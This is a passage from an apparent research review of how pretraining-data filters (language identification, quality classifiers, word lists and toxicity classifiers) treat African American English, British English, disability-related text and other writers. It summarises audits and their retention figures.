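The researchers read the paragraphs that had failed and found two causes. Some paragraphs were in English but contained so many names of people, places and products that the software mistook them for another language. Others really were in another language, because the page switched between languages or repeated its content in Chinese, for example. Neither cause involves learner grammar, so a non-native writer might pass the check with a page written entirely in English with few local names. A fluent bilingual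 who mixes languages could have a whole page removed, because developers usually apply the check to whole documents.

The audit probably understates the loss because Lucy and colleagues included only pages that fastText had already scored above 0.5 for English. A related problem affects South Asian languages when people type them in Latin letters, as many do online. According to *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025), confidence cutoffs put such text at higher risk of removal, and large multilingual corpora mostly omit it.

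The quality classifiers did not show this pattern. With topic, length and type of owner held constant, pages from the United States scored about 0.06 standard deviations below pages from Asia on the classifier for the GPT-3 mix, and about 0.15 below on the Wikipedia classifier. On the classifier based on Reddit links, the American pages scored very slightly higher. So the evidence of a penalty for Asian pages comes from language identification and, to a lesser degree, perplexity.

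### Individuals, organisations and national wealth

Lucy and colleagues found that the filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages. They had expected the reverse, because organisations can pay editors and individuals are more likely to write colloquially. The strict cutoff with the GPT-3 mix kept 15 percent of individuals' pages and 8 percent of organisations' pages. For fastText the figures were 17 and 8 percent. The Gopher rules removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations' pages.

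Organisations run most of the online shops and product catalogues, which score badly whoever writes them. But individuals also did better when the researchers compared pages on the same topic. With the GPT-3 mix, individuals scored significantly higher in 92 percent of topics. The one exception was the classifier based on pages cited by Wikipedia, with which individuals did better in only 32 percent. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and used fewer of the common English words that the Gopher rules check for.

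This counts against the idea that filters keep corporate prose and remove ordinary people's writing. It is weaker evidence about nonstandard writing, because people with personal websites are not typical. The most common roles on these about pages included artist, director, designer, photographer and writer, and many of these people probably use their sites to find work, which gives them good reason to check their spelling.

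National wealth did not predict the scores either. Scores from three filters initially showed a weak correlation with a country's economic output, but it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded China, which has a very large economy and often had the lowest scores. The high-school study did find a link with local wealth, but home values were no longer significant once the regression included race or voting. Neither audit therefore strongly supports the idea that filters select for wealth itself.

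### Writers the audits could not identify

Neither audit recorded disability or neurotype. The school statistics describe a student body and its neighbourhood, so they don't separate articles by autistic or dyslexic students from others at the same school. Lucy and colleagues analysed only social roles that appeared on at least 1,000 websites. They also left out race and gender, partly because people state these less often on "about" pages and software might infer them incorrectly.

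Small groups are hard to study even with 10.3 million sites. The researchers found only about 21 sites by people who use neopronouns such as "xe" and "xem", which was too few to analyse. Some neurodivergent writers mention a diagnosis on their about pages, so a similar search might find enough of them to study. It would miss writers who don't disclose a diagnosis, and they may write about different subjects from those who do.

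The tools for identifying authors may also work less well on unusual writing, so an audit can lose some of the writers it most needs to include before it tests any filters. For example, the software that found place names relies partly on standard capital letters, so a writer who types everything in lower case could drop out of the geographical comparison.

### Tests of newer classifiers

Both audits tested filters from 2023 or earlier, each on its own. A full pipeline removes more text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that the English check alone leaves 28.2 percent of the tokens in the DCLM pool, before the quality classifier keeps only the top-scoring tenth.

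The most direct successor is *QuRating* (2024), which uses a language model to rate the same about-page data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 compared about 250,000 pairs of texts and chose the text in each pair that had the better writing style, had more facts, had more educational value or required more expertise. The researchers trained a smaller model to predict these choices and used its ratings to select 10 percent of the pages.

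The results resembled those of the older filters, but the differences between groups were slightly smaller. Selection for educational value kept 18 percent of pages from pathologists' sites and 6 percent from bands' sites. Selection for required expertise kept 6 percent of pages from quilters and 6 percent from people who called themselves "mommy". Selection for writing style kept 12 percent of pages from Southern and Western Europe and 8 percent from Eastern and Southern Asia. Regional gaps can depend on the choice of instructions, since selection for expertise kept about 10 percent of pages from both Southern Asia and North America.

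The instructions for writing style asked for "polished and beautiful" text. To check the rater, the researchers themselves ranked ten sample texts from best to worst. They placed a child's story with several misspellings eighth, below a restaurant review and a Reddit post and above a collection of spam messages. A dyslexic adult's unedited page might well get a similar rating. But developers have little reason to select for writing style, because doing so improved the trained models only a little.

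*QuRating* also supports the earlier arithmetic about cutoffs. The moderate differences above come from a soft cutoff, and the differences between topics, roles and regions became far larger when the researchers kept only the top-rated pages.

The evidence on the FineWeb-Edu classifier itself is about style and includes no information about authors. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tested three classifiers on 100,000 web pages before and after the pages were rewritten in Wikipedia style. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average scores from the two Nvidia classifiers rose slightly more. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 percent of pages moved from below the usual cutoff of 3 to above it. The average also rose in each of 26 subject areas, so topic can't be the whole explanation. But the original pages were ordinary web text, and a page written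 in dialect might gain more or less from the same rewriting.

Topic still accounts for much of what the FineWeb-Edu classifier does. *Organize the Web* (2025) measured the mix of topics and page formats that the classifier selects, then picked pages at random in the same proportions. This recovered 84 percent of the classifier's average benefit on benchmarks. The DCLM classifier was harder to imitate in this way. It also scored websites differently by language. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* gives an average DCLM score of 0.367 for non-English websites and 0.041 for English ones, while FineWeb-Edu scored both at about 0.22. These scores don't measure how either classifier treats English by non-native writers, but they do show that a finding about one modern filter can't be assumed to hold for another.

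Most other recent audits examine the people a text mentions rather than its author. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) counts the mentions of Western and post-colonial men and women that filters remove, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tests harm filters on sentences that mention a gender or region. Anyone could have written a sentence about a transgender person, so these results can't substitute for retention rates by author. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) does assign regions to the pages in FineWeb, mostly by web address, and finds that the amount of text per region differs by a factor of more than 100. Those pages have already passed the filters, so the imbalance may have existed in the crawl before filtering.

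The nearest parallel outside text is *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), an audit of a filter that keeps the 30 percent of image and caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP model scores as the best matches. The filter more often removed captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities, pictures that software classified as showing older women or younger men, and material from non-Western sources.

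Testing filters on dialect avoids the problem of unknown authors. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests 16 filters, including some that use large language models, on African American English.

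## African American English in training corpora and current filters

The most direct evidence on how filters treat a dialect comes from *Data Caricatures*, by Nicholas Deas, Blake Vente and colleagues. They counted documents in African American English (AAE) in 12 open corpora, asked native speakers to judge a sample of them, and tested 16 filters on AAE and mainstream American English.

### Counts in 12 corpora

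Deas and colleagues searched billions of documents using a classifier that earlier researchers had trained on tweets. It estimates the probability that a text is in AAE, and the team counted a document as AAE when AAE was the most probable label. They searched a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the four largest corpora.

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAE | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 684,099 | 0.18% |
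| RefinedWeb | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| Dolmino | 53,937 | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 317,178 | 0.02% |
| OpenWebText | 858 | 0.01% |
| DCLM (sample) | 11,673 | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

The share of documents labelled AAE is highest in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool that lets developers try out their own filters, and lowest in FineWeb-Edu, which has one of the strictest filters. FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb, so their shares give a rough retention ratio of 0.03. A FineWeb document labelled AAE was therefore about 30 times less likely than the average document to pass the filter for educational value. Topic could explain much of this difference, since song lyrics and forum chat would score badly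 for educational value in any dialect.

Two of the percentages don't match the counts beside them. Dividing RedPajama-v2's 684,099 documents by its sample of 176 million gives 0.39 percent, and the same calculation for Olmo-mix gives 0.13 percent. AAE is still well under 1 percent of every corpus, but the order of the corpora in the middle of the table is uncertain.

Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the roughly 10 percent of Americans who speak AAE. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because many AAE speakers write online in mainstream English and many English web pages come from other countries. The share of AAE in the unfiltered web would be a fairer baseline.

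Later work has repeated the figures without such caveats. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites the range from 0.007 to 0.18 percent and concludes that models are "structurally starved" of good text in the dialect. The percentages alone can't establish that, since 0.12 percent of Dolma is still 3.1 million documents. Whether that is enough depends on what the documents contain and how many are really in AAE.

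### The C4 word list, before and after

C4 exists in two versions, one filtered with its list of banned words and one not, so the list's effect on AAE is easy to measure. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and documents labelled AAE from 447,032 to 280,604. It kept 92 percent of all documents but only 63 percent of those labelled AAE, a retention rate 0.68 times the overall one. An earlier audit of C4 also found that the list removed AAE disproportionately.

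Filtering with the list of banned words also changed the grammar of the AAE that remained. Deas and colleagues used a second program to look for 17 grammatical features, such as the "be" in "he be driving", and all of them became less frequent after filtering. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and far less prominent afterwards. They suggest that the list may affect AAE speakers differently depending on their region and class.

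The word list also removed some inappropriate text, as intended. Native speakers judged 48.1 percent of AAE texts in the version without the list inappropriate for a language model to produce, compared with 28.9 percent in the version with it. If those rates hold for all the labelled documents, roughly a fifth or more of the AAE documents that the list removed would have been acceptable to these speakers.

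### Sixteen filters on two dialects

To test the filters, Deas and colleagues took 235,490 texts from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier had labelled AAE with a probability of at least 0.8. They compared these with an equal number that it had labelled as the English of white Americans at the same threshold. The 16 filters included a language identifier, toxicity classifiers, a perplexity filter, several classifiers trained on a reference corpus, and filters based on large language models. The team converted all the scores to a common scale, on which a higher score means a filter is more likely to keep the text.

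Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language and toxicity filters, gave AAE a lower average score than mainstream American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in reward models.

The count of 13 doesn't show how large the differences were. The researchers' chart marks only nine of the 16 differences as statistically significant, so at least four of the 13 lower scores could be due to chance. In samples this large, even a tiny difference is usually significant, which suggests that the other seven filters gave the two groups nearly the same average score. The test also applied no cutoffs, so it gives no retention rates, and average scores alone can't predict them, as the earlier example with two bell curves showed.

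### The two Wikipedia exceptions

Three filters gave AAE the higher average score, and two were classifiers that used only Wikipedia as their reference corpus. This is surprising because Wikipedia is written in edited, mainstream prose. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual view that filtering as a whole removes minority dialects.

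Training a filter on Wikipedia does not seem to protect AAE in general. Three other filters in the test were also trained on Wikipedia, and all three gave AAE lower scores. Two were classifiers trained on Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. The third was a perplexity filter, whose lower scores for AAE are expected from the formula for perplexity.

A dialect expression that is rare both in Wikipedia and on the web has little effect on a quality classifier's score, so topic can have more influence. Topic may well have favoured the AAE group here. The dialect classifier tends to label text as AAE when it contains the names of rappers, and Wikipedia has many articles about musicians. One C4 text labelled AAE is a report, mostly in mainstream English, on a feud between the rappers Drake and Meek Mill. A page like that could easily resemble an encyclopedia more than an online shop or a personal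 blog does. Researchers would have to compare AAE and mainstream pages on the same topics to test this explanation.

A higher average score also doesn't guarantee that more AAE ends up in the corpus. One of the two Wikipedia classifiers comes from the original RedPajama, where only 0.007 percent of documents have the AAE label. Other steps in that pipeline may have removed the AAE. AAE pages may also have scored slightly better on average but seldom reached the high scores that a strict cutoff requires.

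### Dialogue, tweets and song lyrics

Deas and colleagues also ran the 16 filters on AAE from three known sources: interviews from the CORAAL collection, 50,000 tweets, and the full lyrics of 10,000 hip-hop and rap songs. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes CORAAL as spontaneous speech from several regions and generations.

The 16 filters seem to respond more to genre, vocabulary and spelling than to AAE grammar. Eleven scored the interview dialogue highest, even though it contains the everyday grammar of native AAE speakers, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The interviews contain less slang and fewer creative spellings than tweets or lyrics, and they lack the repeated choruses of songs.

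The comparison can't show how much the dialect lowers a writer's score within each genre, because it includes no mainstream interviews, tweets or lyrics. Country songs might score as badly as rap songs. A fair test would compare, for example, AAE interviews with interviews of white speakers from the same towns.

The scores also don't account for simple length rules. The tweets averaged about 20 words, so nearly all of them would fail the 50-word minimum in the Gopher rules, which *FineWeb2* (2025) still applies to every language. The dialogue excerpts averaged 60. A developer who used the whole pipeline might lose a lot of short AAE text before any of these 16 filters scored it.

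Interviews like these are also rare online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may affect how much AAE a corpus contains more than the filters do. They found that only about 5 percent of the AAE documents in C4 came from sites on a list of 99,000 popular ones. Most of those were entertainment sites, including ones with hip-hop lyrics. Of all the AAE documents across the corpora, 17 percent appeared in more than one corpus.

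### How much of the labelled text was AAE

The dialect classifier is the study's main weakness. Three native speakers of AAE, all with a background in linguistics or language technology, judged 1,054 C4 texts that the classifier had labelled AAE. They agreed well on whether a text had features of AAE (kappa = 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In every range of the classifier's confidence, they found such features in fewer than half the texts.

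| Classifier's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features, according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong most often when its confidence was highest. Deas and colleagues think it reacts to individual words, such as the abbreviations and artists' names in lists of search terms. A page full of rappers' names can thus get a higher AAE score than a real conversation. The classifier also confused other varieties with AAE, as it did with a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

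This matters for the filter test, which used only texts with a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, native speakers confirmed about 30 percent of the texts in that range. The rate could be even lower in RedPajama-v2, which supplied 235,490 such texts, compared with only 1,042 in all of C4. C4's punctuation rule removes many keyword lists, so these lists may account for much of the difference.

A sensible filter should reject keyword lists. If these lists made up much of the "AAE" group, the group's average score would be low even if the filters treated real AAE fairly. Mainstream articles about rappers, if mislabeled as AAE, would instead pull the two groups' averages closer together. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one. To correct for label errors, researchers would first need native speakers to check a sample from RedPajama-v2 itself.

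The counts in the 12 corpora have the same problem, and they may also leave out some AAE documents. Native speakers read only documents that the classifier had labelled AAE, so we can't tell from the study how many AAE documents the classifier missed. It would probably not label a long page with only a few paragraphs of dialect as AAE. Researchers can't make even an imperfect count like this one for text by autistic writers.

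Length is another possible explanation for the lower scores. The AAE texts in the filter test were about a third shorter than the mainstream ones, averaging 510 against 785. If length mattered as much here as it did for the school newspapers' opinion pieces, this difference alone would lower the AAE texts' scores on the GPT-3 filter by 5 or 6 points out of 100 relative to the mainstream texts. Comparing texts of equal length would have removed any such effect.

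### Whose AAE the corpora contain

Text with features of AAE may not come from people who speak it. The native speakers confirmed that some texts in filtered C4 had AAE features, but judged 51 percent of those texts unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of that 51 percent did not seem to be written by a human. The rest included social media posts by companies imitating the dialect, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below", and forum posts that exaggerated it.

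Song lyrics are overrepresented too. About 12 percent of the AAE documents in filtered C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with a hip-hop song, as did nearly 15 percent in the version without the word list. Deas and colleagues consider these figures minimums, since their collection of lyrics was incomplete and spelling differences hide matches. But eight tokens can be an ordinary phrase that a songwriter happened to use. Lyrics are real AAE, but few people talk to a chatbot in the style of rap lyrics.

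The native speakers judged 28.9 percent of the AAE texts in filtered C4 inappropriate for a model to produce, and 24.5 percent likely to reinforce stereotypes. These figures are rough because the three judges rarely agreed. Their kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 (no better than chance) for stereotypes, and both values were calculated from only about 14 texts. The researchers left the two terms undefined so that the judges would apply their own views.

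The judges also had to say what a model should write, but text that a model shouldn't imitate could still help it understand its users. A model might need to read a lot of swearing to understand an angry message, even if it never swears itself. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Black Americans, who tended to want chatbots to use mainstream English by default in formal settings and were more interested in AAE for informal ones.

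For these reasons, a corpus with more AAE-labelled text isn't necessarily better for AAE speakers. Simply loosening the filters would let in more everyday writing, but also more adverts, machine-written pages and lyrics. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 can use key features of AAE, but often differ from speakers in how frequently and in what contexts they use them. Unrepresentative training text could cause such errors, although the study did not trace them to the data. It recommends adding primary sources in the dialect. Deas and colleagues want AAE speakers to help choose such sources, and warn that collecting their writing without consent could put their privacy at risk.

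### American English as the default

Unequal representation also affects high-status varieties. British English is taught as a standard in schools in many countries, but American English is more common in training data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) measured the imbalance by counting how often each word in 1,813 pairs of American and British variants appears in six pretraining corpora. Of these pairs, 1,538 differ in spelling, such as "color" and "colour", and 275 are different words for the same thing, such as "elevator" and "lift".

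| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% |

The spelling figures are more reliable, because a count of "lift" also includes sentences about lifting boxes. American forms were also the majority in all 21 datasets for later training that Nayeem and Rafiei examined. They made up 76 percent of the 28.9 million matches overall and 81 percent of those in the data on human preferences and safety.

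Nayeem and Rafiei did not test any filters or compare a corpus before and after filtering. The American majority could reflect who writes the English-language web, so their counts are evidence that American English dominates these corpora but not that filters exclude other varieties. British English is also far more common than AAE, accounting for about a quarter of the spelling matches in most of these corpora, although a share of word pairs isn't directly comparable with a share of documents.

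Models' writing shows the same imbalance. Ten models answered 600 questions in about 50 words each, and a program compared the phrases in their answers with those in American and British books. On news articles, this program identified the right variety 93 percent of the time. When the instructions specified "English", the program classed 66 to 79 percent of each model's answers as American. When they specified British English, it still classed 30 to 70 percent as American, depending on the model and the type of question.

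The part of the study most relevant to filters measures how well models predict American and British English. Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten models pairs of short sentences that differed in one word, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". They kept only pairs with the same number of tokens in both sentences, so that a longer encoding couldn't explain the result. All ten models predicted the British version less well. The average gap in log probability was 0.19 to 0.42 per token, which makes the perplexity of the British sentence 21 to 52 percent higher.

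The ten models were five pairs, each with one version from before the later stages of training and one from after. The gap was larger in the later version in every pair. The researchers don't claim that the later training caused this, because they did not control what each developer changed.

British spelling is correct, so these results show that a text can have a higher perplexity without containing any mistakes. But few words on an ordinary page differ between British and American English, so a perplexity filter would probably rank the British version only slightly lower.

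## Toxicity filters and the people they silence

A toxicity filter can wrongly remove a harmless page because of how its author writes or whom it mentions. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give an example of the first error in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They tested Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to leave a discussion. "I saw him yesterday" received a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" received 95 percent, although the two sentences can mean the same thing in African American English (AAE).

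Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, found the second error in the same classifier. It gave "I am a tall person" a score of 0.03 for toxicity and "I am a deaf person" a score of 0.44.

The two errors affect different people. Dialect speakers can have their writing removed whatever its subject, while a filter that reacts to the word "deaf" affects everyone who writes about deafness, including hearing parents and doctors. Hutchinson and colleagues note, however, that disabled people are more likely to discuss disability. Neither example shows whether a filter penalizes disabled people's own writing style.

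### The C4 word list

C4's list of banned words began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene searches. It includes "sex", "porn" and a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the corpus with and without the list, sorting pages by dialect with a classifier trained on tweets.

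| Variety, according to the classifier | Share removed by the list | Retention ratio against white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.72 |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.99 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1 |

*Data Caricatures* later reported a similar AAE loss of 37 percent. Both figures depend on automatic dialect labels, which are often wrong.

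Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the pages the list had removed and used software to group them by vocabulary. The mainly sexual groups held only 31 percent of the pages. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

The list also removed harmless pages. Of the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. They judged most of these pages to be offensive or sexual, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. They recommend that developers stop using such lists on web text.

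### From annotators to classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, so it can pick up their misjudgments. Sap and colleagues studied this problem in two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, which crowdworkers had sorted into categories such as "hateful", "offensive" and "none". In the smaller collection, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42.

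They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets not used in training. The first classifier flagged 46.3 percent of the AAE tweets that crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of such white-aligned tweets. For the second, which used the label "abusive", the equivalent rates were 26.0 and 4.5 percent. Many AAE tweets were therefore flagged that the crowdworkers had not labelled, probably because the classifiers treated words common in AAE as signs of offence wherever they appeared.

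The smaller collection consists of tweets found by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, which may have made the link between AAE and offence stronger than it is in ordinary conversation.

Sap and colleagues also studied 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier gave tweets by African Americans an average probability of 20.0 percent of being offensive, compared with 13.5 percent for tweets by white people. The gap was wider when they compared tweets by dialect, at 38.7 and 18.5 percent. That makes sense, since many African Americans tweet in mainstream English much of the time. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups.

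An experiment by Sap and colleagues gives better evidence that unfamiliarity with the dialect plays a part. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. Without any information about dialect, workers judged that a tweet in African American English (AAE) could offend someone in 42.5 percent of ratings. This fell to 33.1 percent when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers only to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the same tweets would have produced different training labels, and a classifier would have learned something different about AAE from them.

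A classifier can also learn to treat a minority group's name as a sign of toxicity, even when annotators label every comment correctly. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that many toxic comments target minorities, so the names of those minorities appear often among the toxic examples.

Hutchinson and colleagues found this pattern in a public set of comments from Jigsaw. Annotators had applied the toxic label to 21 percent of the comments that mentioned mental illness, compared with 8 percent of all comments. Comments about mental illness also mentioned guns, homelessness and drugs unusually often. Of the 405,000 comments checked for mentions of disability, fewer than 100 mentioned an intellectual or learning disability. A classifier trained on this set would have very few examples of ordinary talk about dyslexia.

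A respectful mention of disability in an ordinary sentence usually has a much smaller effect than the sentence about the deaf person suggests. Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that disability guidelines recommend, such as "a person with dyslexia", raised Perspective's score by only 0.007 on average, while phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. The effect was larger for some kinds of disability. *Automated Ableism* (2023) later tested four commercial sentiment tools and two toxicity detectors, and all of them rated sentences worse merely for containing disability terms.

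### Seven filters on the same web pages

Each of these audits examined one filter or one kind of training data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and their data to see which filters developers use against harmful content. They then compared several filters on the same text.

They found eight approaches, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked web addresses and human review. They also found that developers now disclose less. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 described no such filtering of pretraining data, and Google's report on Gemma covered it in a short paragraph. Dolma's developers, unusually, checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. The filters that outsiders can test may therefore differ from those behind the most widely used chatbots.

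Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They used software to find people's names in the text and look them up in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. They divided the mentions, about 128,000 per sample, into men and women of Western origin and men and women of post-colonial origin. The post-colonial category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then ran seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed.

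| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, cutoff 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier (Dolma) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier (the Pile) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
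| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters consistently remove women more than men. This is broadly right, though with HateBase the post-colonial men lost slightly more than the Western women, and with Perspective the groups hardly differed. The differences look larger as removal rates than as retention rates. The profanity-check classifier removed Western women about four times as often as Western men, but it kept over 99 percent of both. The C4 list kept Western women at 0.98 times the rate of Western men.

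The quality classifiers had a far larger effect, in the opposite direction. With OpenWebText as the reference corpus, Western men had a retention ratio of 0.83 against Western women. Checking only the toxicity filter would therefore miss most of the imbalance in this test.

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only the mentions in sentences that the harm filters flagged, so a pipeline that drops whole pages, as C4's does, would remove more mentions.

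Part of the gap between women and men comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five for Western women before filtering. Many developers would want those sentences removed, but other removals are harder to defend. The five most frequent matches for the HateBase list included "married to" and "of white".

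The choice of classifier also matters, because different classifiers flag different sentences as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. A quality filter can't replace a toxicity filter. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85 percent of all sentences and more than 90 percent of those the harm filters had flagged.

These rates apply only to text about well-known people, and the benchmark did not include disability as a category.

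### Newer moderation models

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so developers and websites will have to replace it. Many of the likely replacements are language models that apply a written policy to a text. Unlike a word list, they can in principle take context into account.

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test for toxicity filters because the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a greeting from a friend. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation models and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). Members of the groups concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory.

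The models agreed poorly with the majority of these judges. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, and no model scored above 0.04 on the n-word. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its designers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so a standalone social media post is an unfair test, but a developer who used it on web text would have the same problem.

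Agreement among the judges was low, however. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the judgments and, in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, report a Krippendorff's alpha (read like kappa) of 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The models did best on the slur where the judges agreed most and worst where they agreed least. Part of the apparent failure on the n-word may therefore come from the lack of a stable right answer, though that doesn't justify flagging everything.

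Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. This brought GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model closer to the human judges, but made Llama 3 and another general model worse. They added a sentence allowing reclaimed language to the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model. Its F1 score for recognizing reclaimed use, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for both derogatory and reclaimed posts, so most of the gain came from greater leniency. The general models in this test date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

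The recent evidence on dialect comes from toxic-bert, an older kind of classifier that is publicly available and was trained on Jigsaw comments. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran it on 10,000 tweets labelled AAE and 10,000 labelled mainstream. The AAE tweets averaged 0.28 for toxicity and the mainstream tweets 0.15. For "identity hate" the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. Ghimire did not match the tweets for meaning and assumed all of them were harmless, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in toxicity. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets accounts for most of the gap.

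Newer models can also miss hostility towards disabled people. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, tested whether four large language models could spot subtle hostility towards autistic people. The models recognized language related to autism but often missed what made a comment offensive. A filter with this weakness would leave autistic people exposed to abuse and still remove harmless text about them. The test can't show whether such models misjudge text written by autistic people.

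### What filtering prevents and what it costs

The case for toxicity filters is that a model trained on abusive text will produce abusive text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested this at DeepMind by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. The strictest cutoff, 0.05, left 22 percent of the documents. They had each model continue each harmless prompt 25 times. The chance that at least one continuation scored as toxic was 44 percent for the ordinary model and 17 percent for the strictly filtered one.

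Welbl and colleagues had used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the results. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers, found this to be a wider problem. Because a classifier's errors can look like success when it is used for both tasks, Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the output, and the raters agreed that filtering had made it less toxic. Average human toxicity ratings fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for continuations of AAE tweets, and from 0.10 to 0.04 for continuations of white-aligned tweets. The figures are rough, with 100 samples per group, but they suggest that AAE speakers also benefit from filtering because they receive less toxic output.

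The filtered models predict some people's text less well. Before filtering, the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) was already 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, so its perplexity was more than twice as high on AAE. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on AAE.

Filtering also created new gaps. The ordinary model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, but predictions for them worsened the most.

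Xu and colleagues found larger differences when they detoxified a finished model, GPT-2, instead of filtering its pretraining text. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. With another method, the gap between AAE and equivalent white-aligned tweets widened steadily as they increased the strength. Perplexity on AAE was about three times as high at the start and nearly 400 times as high at the strongest setting shown, though no developer would ship a model in that state.

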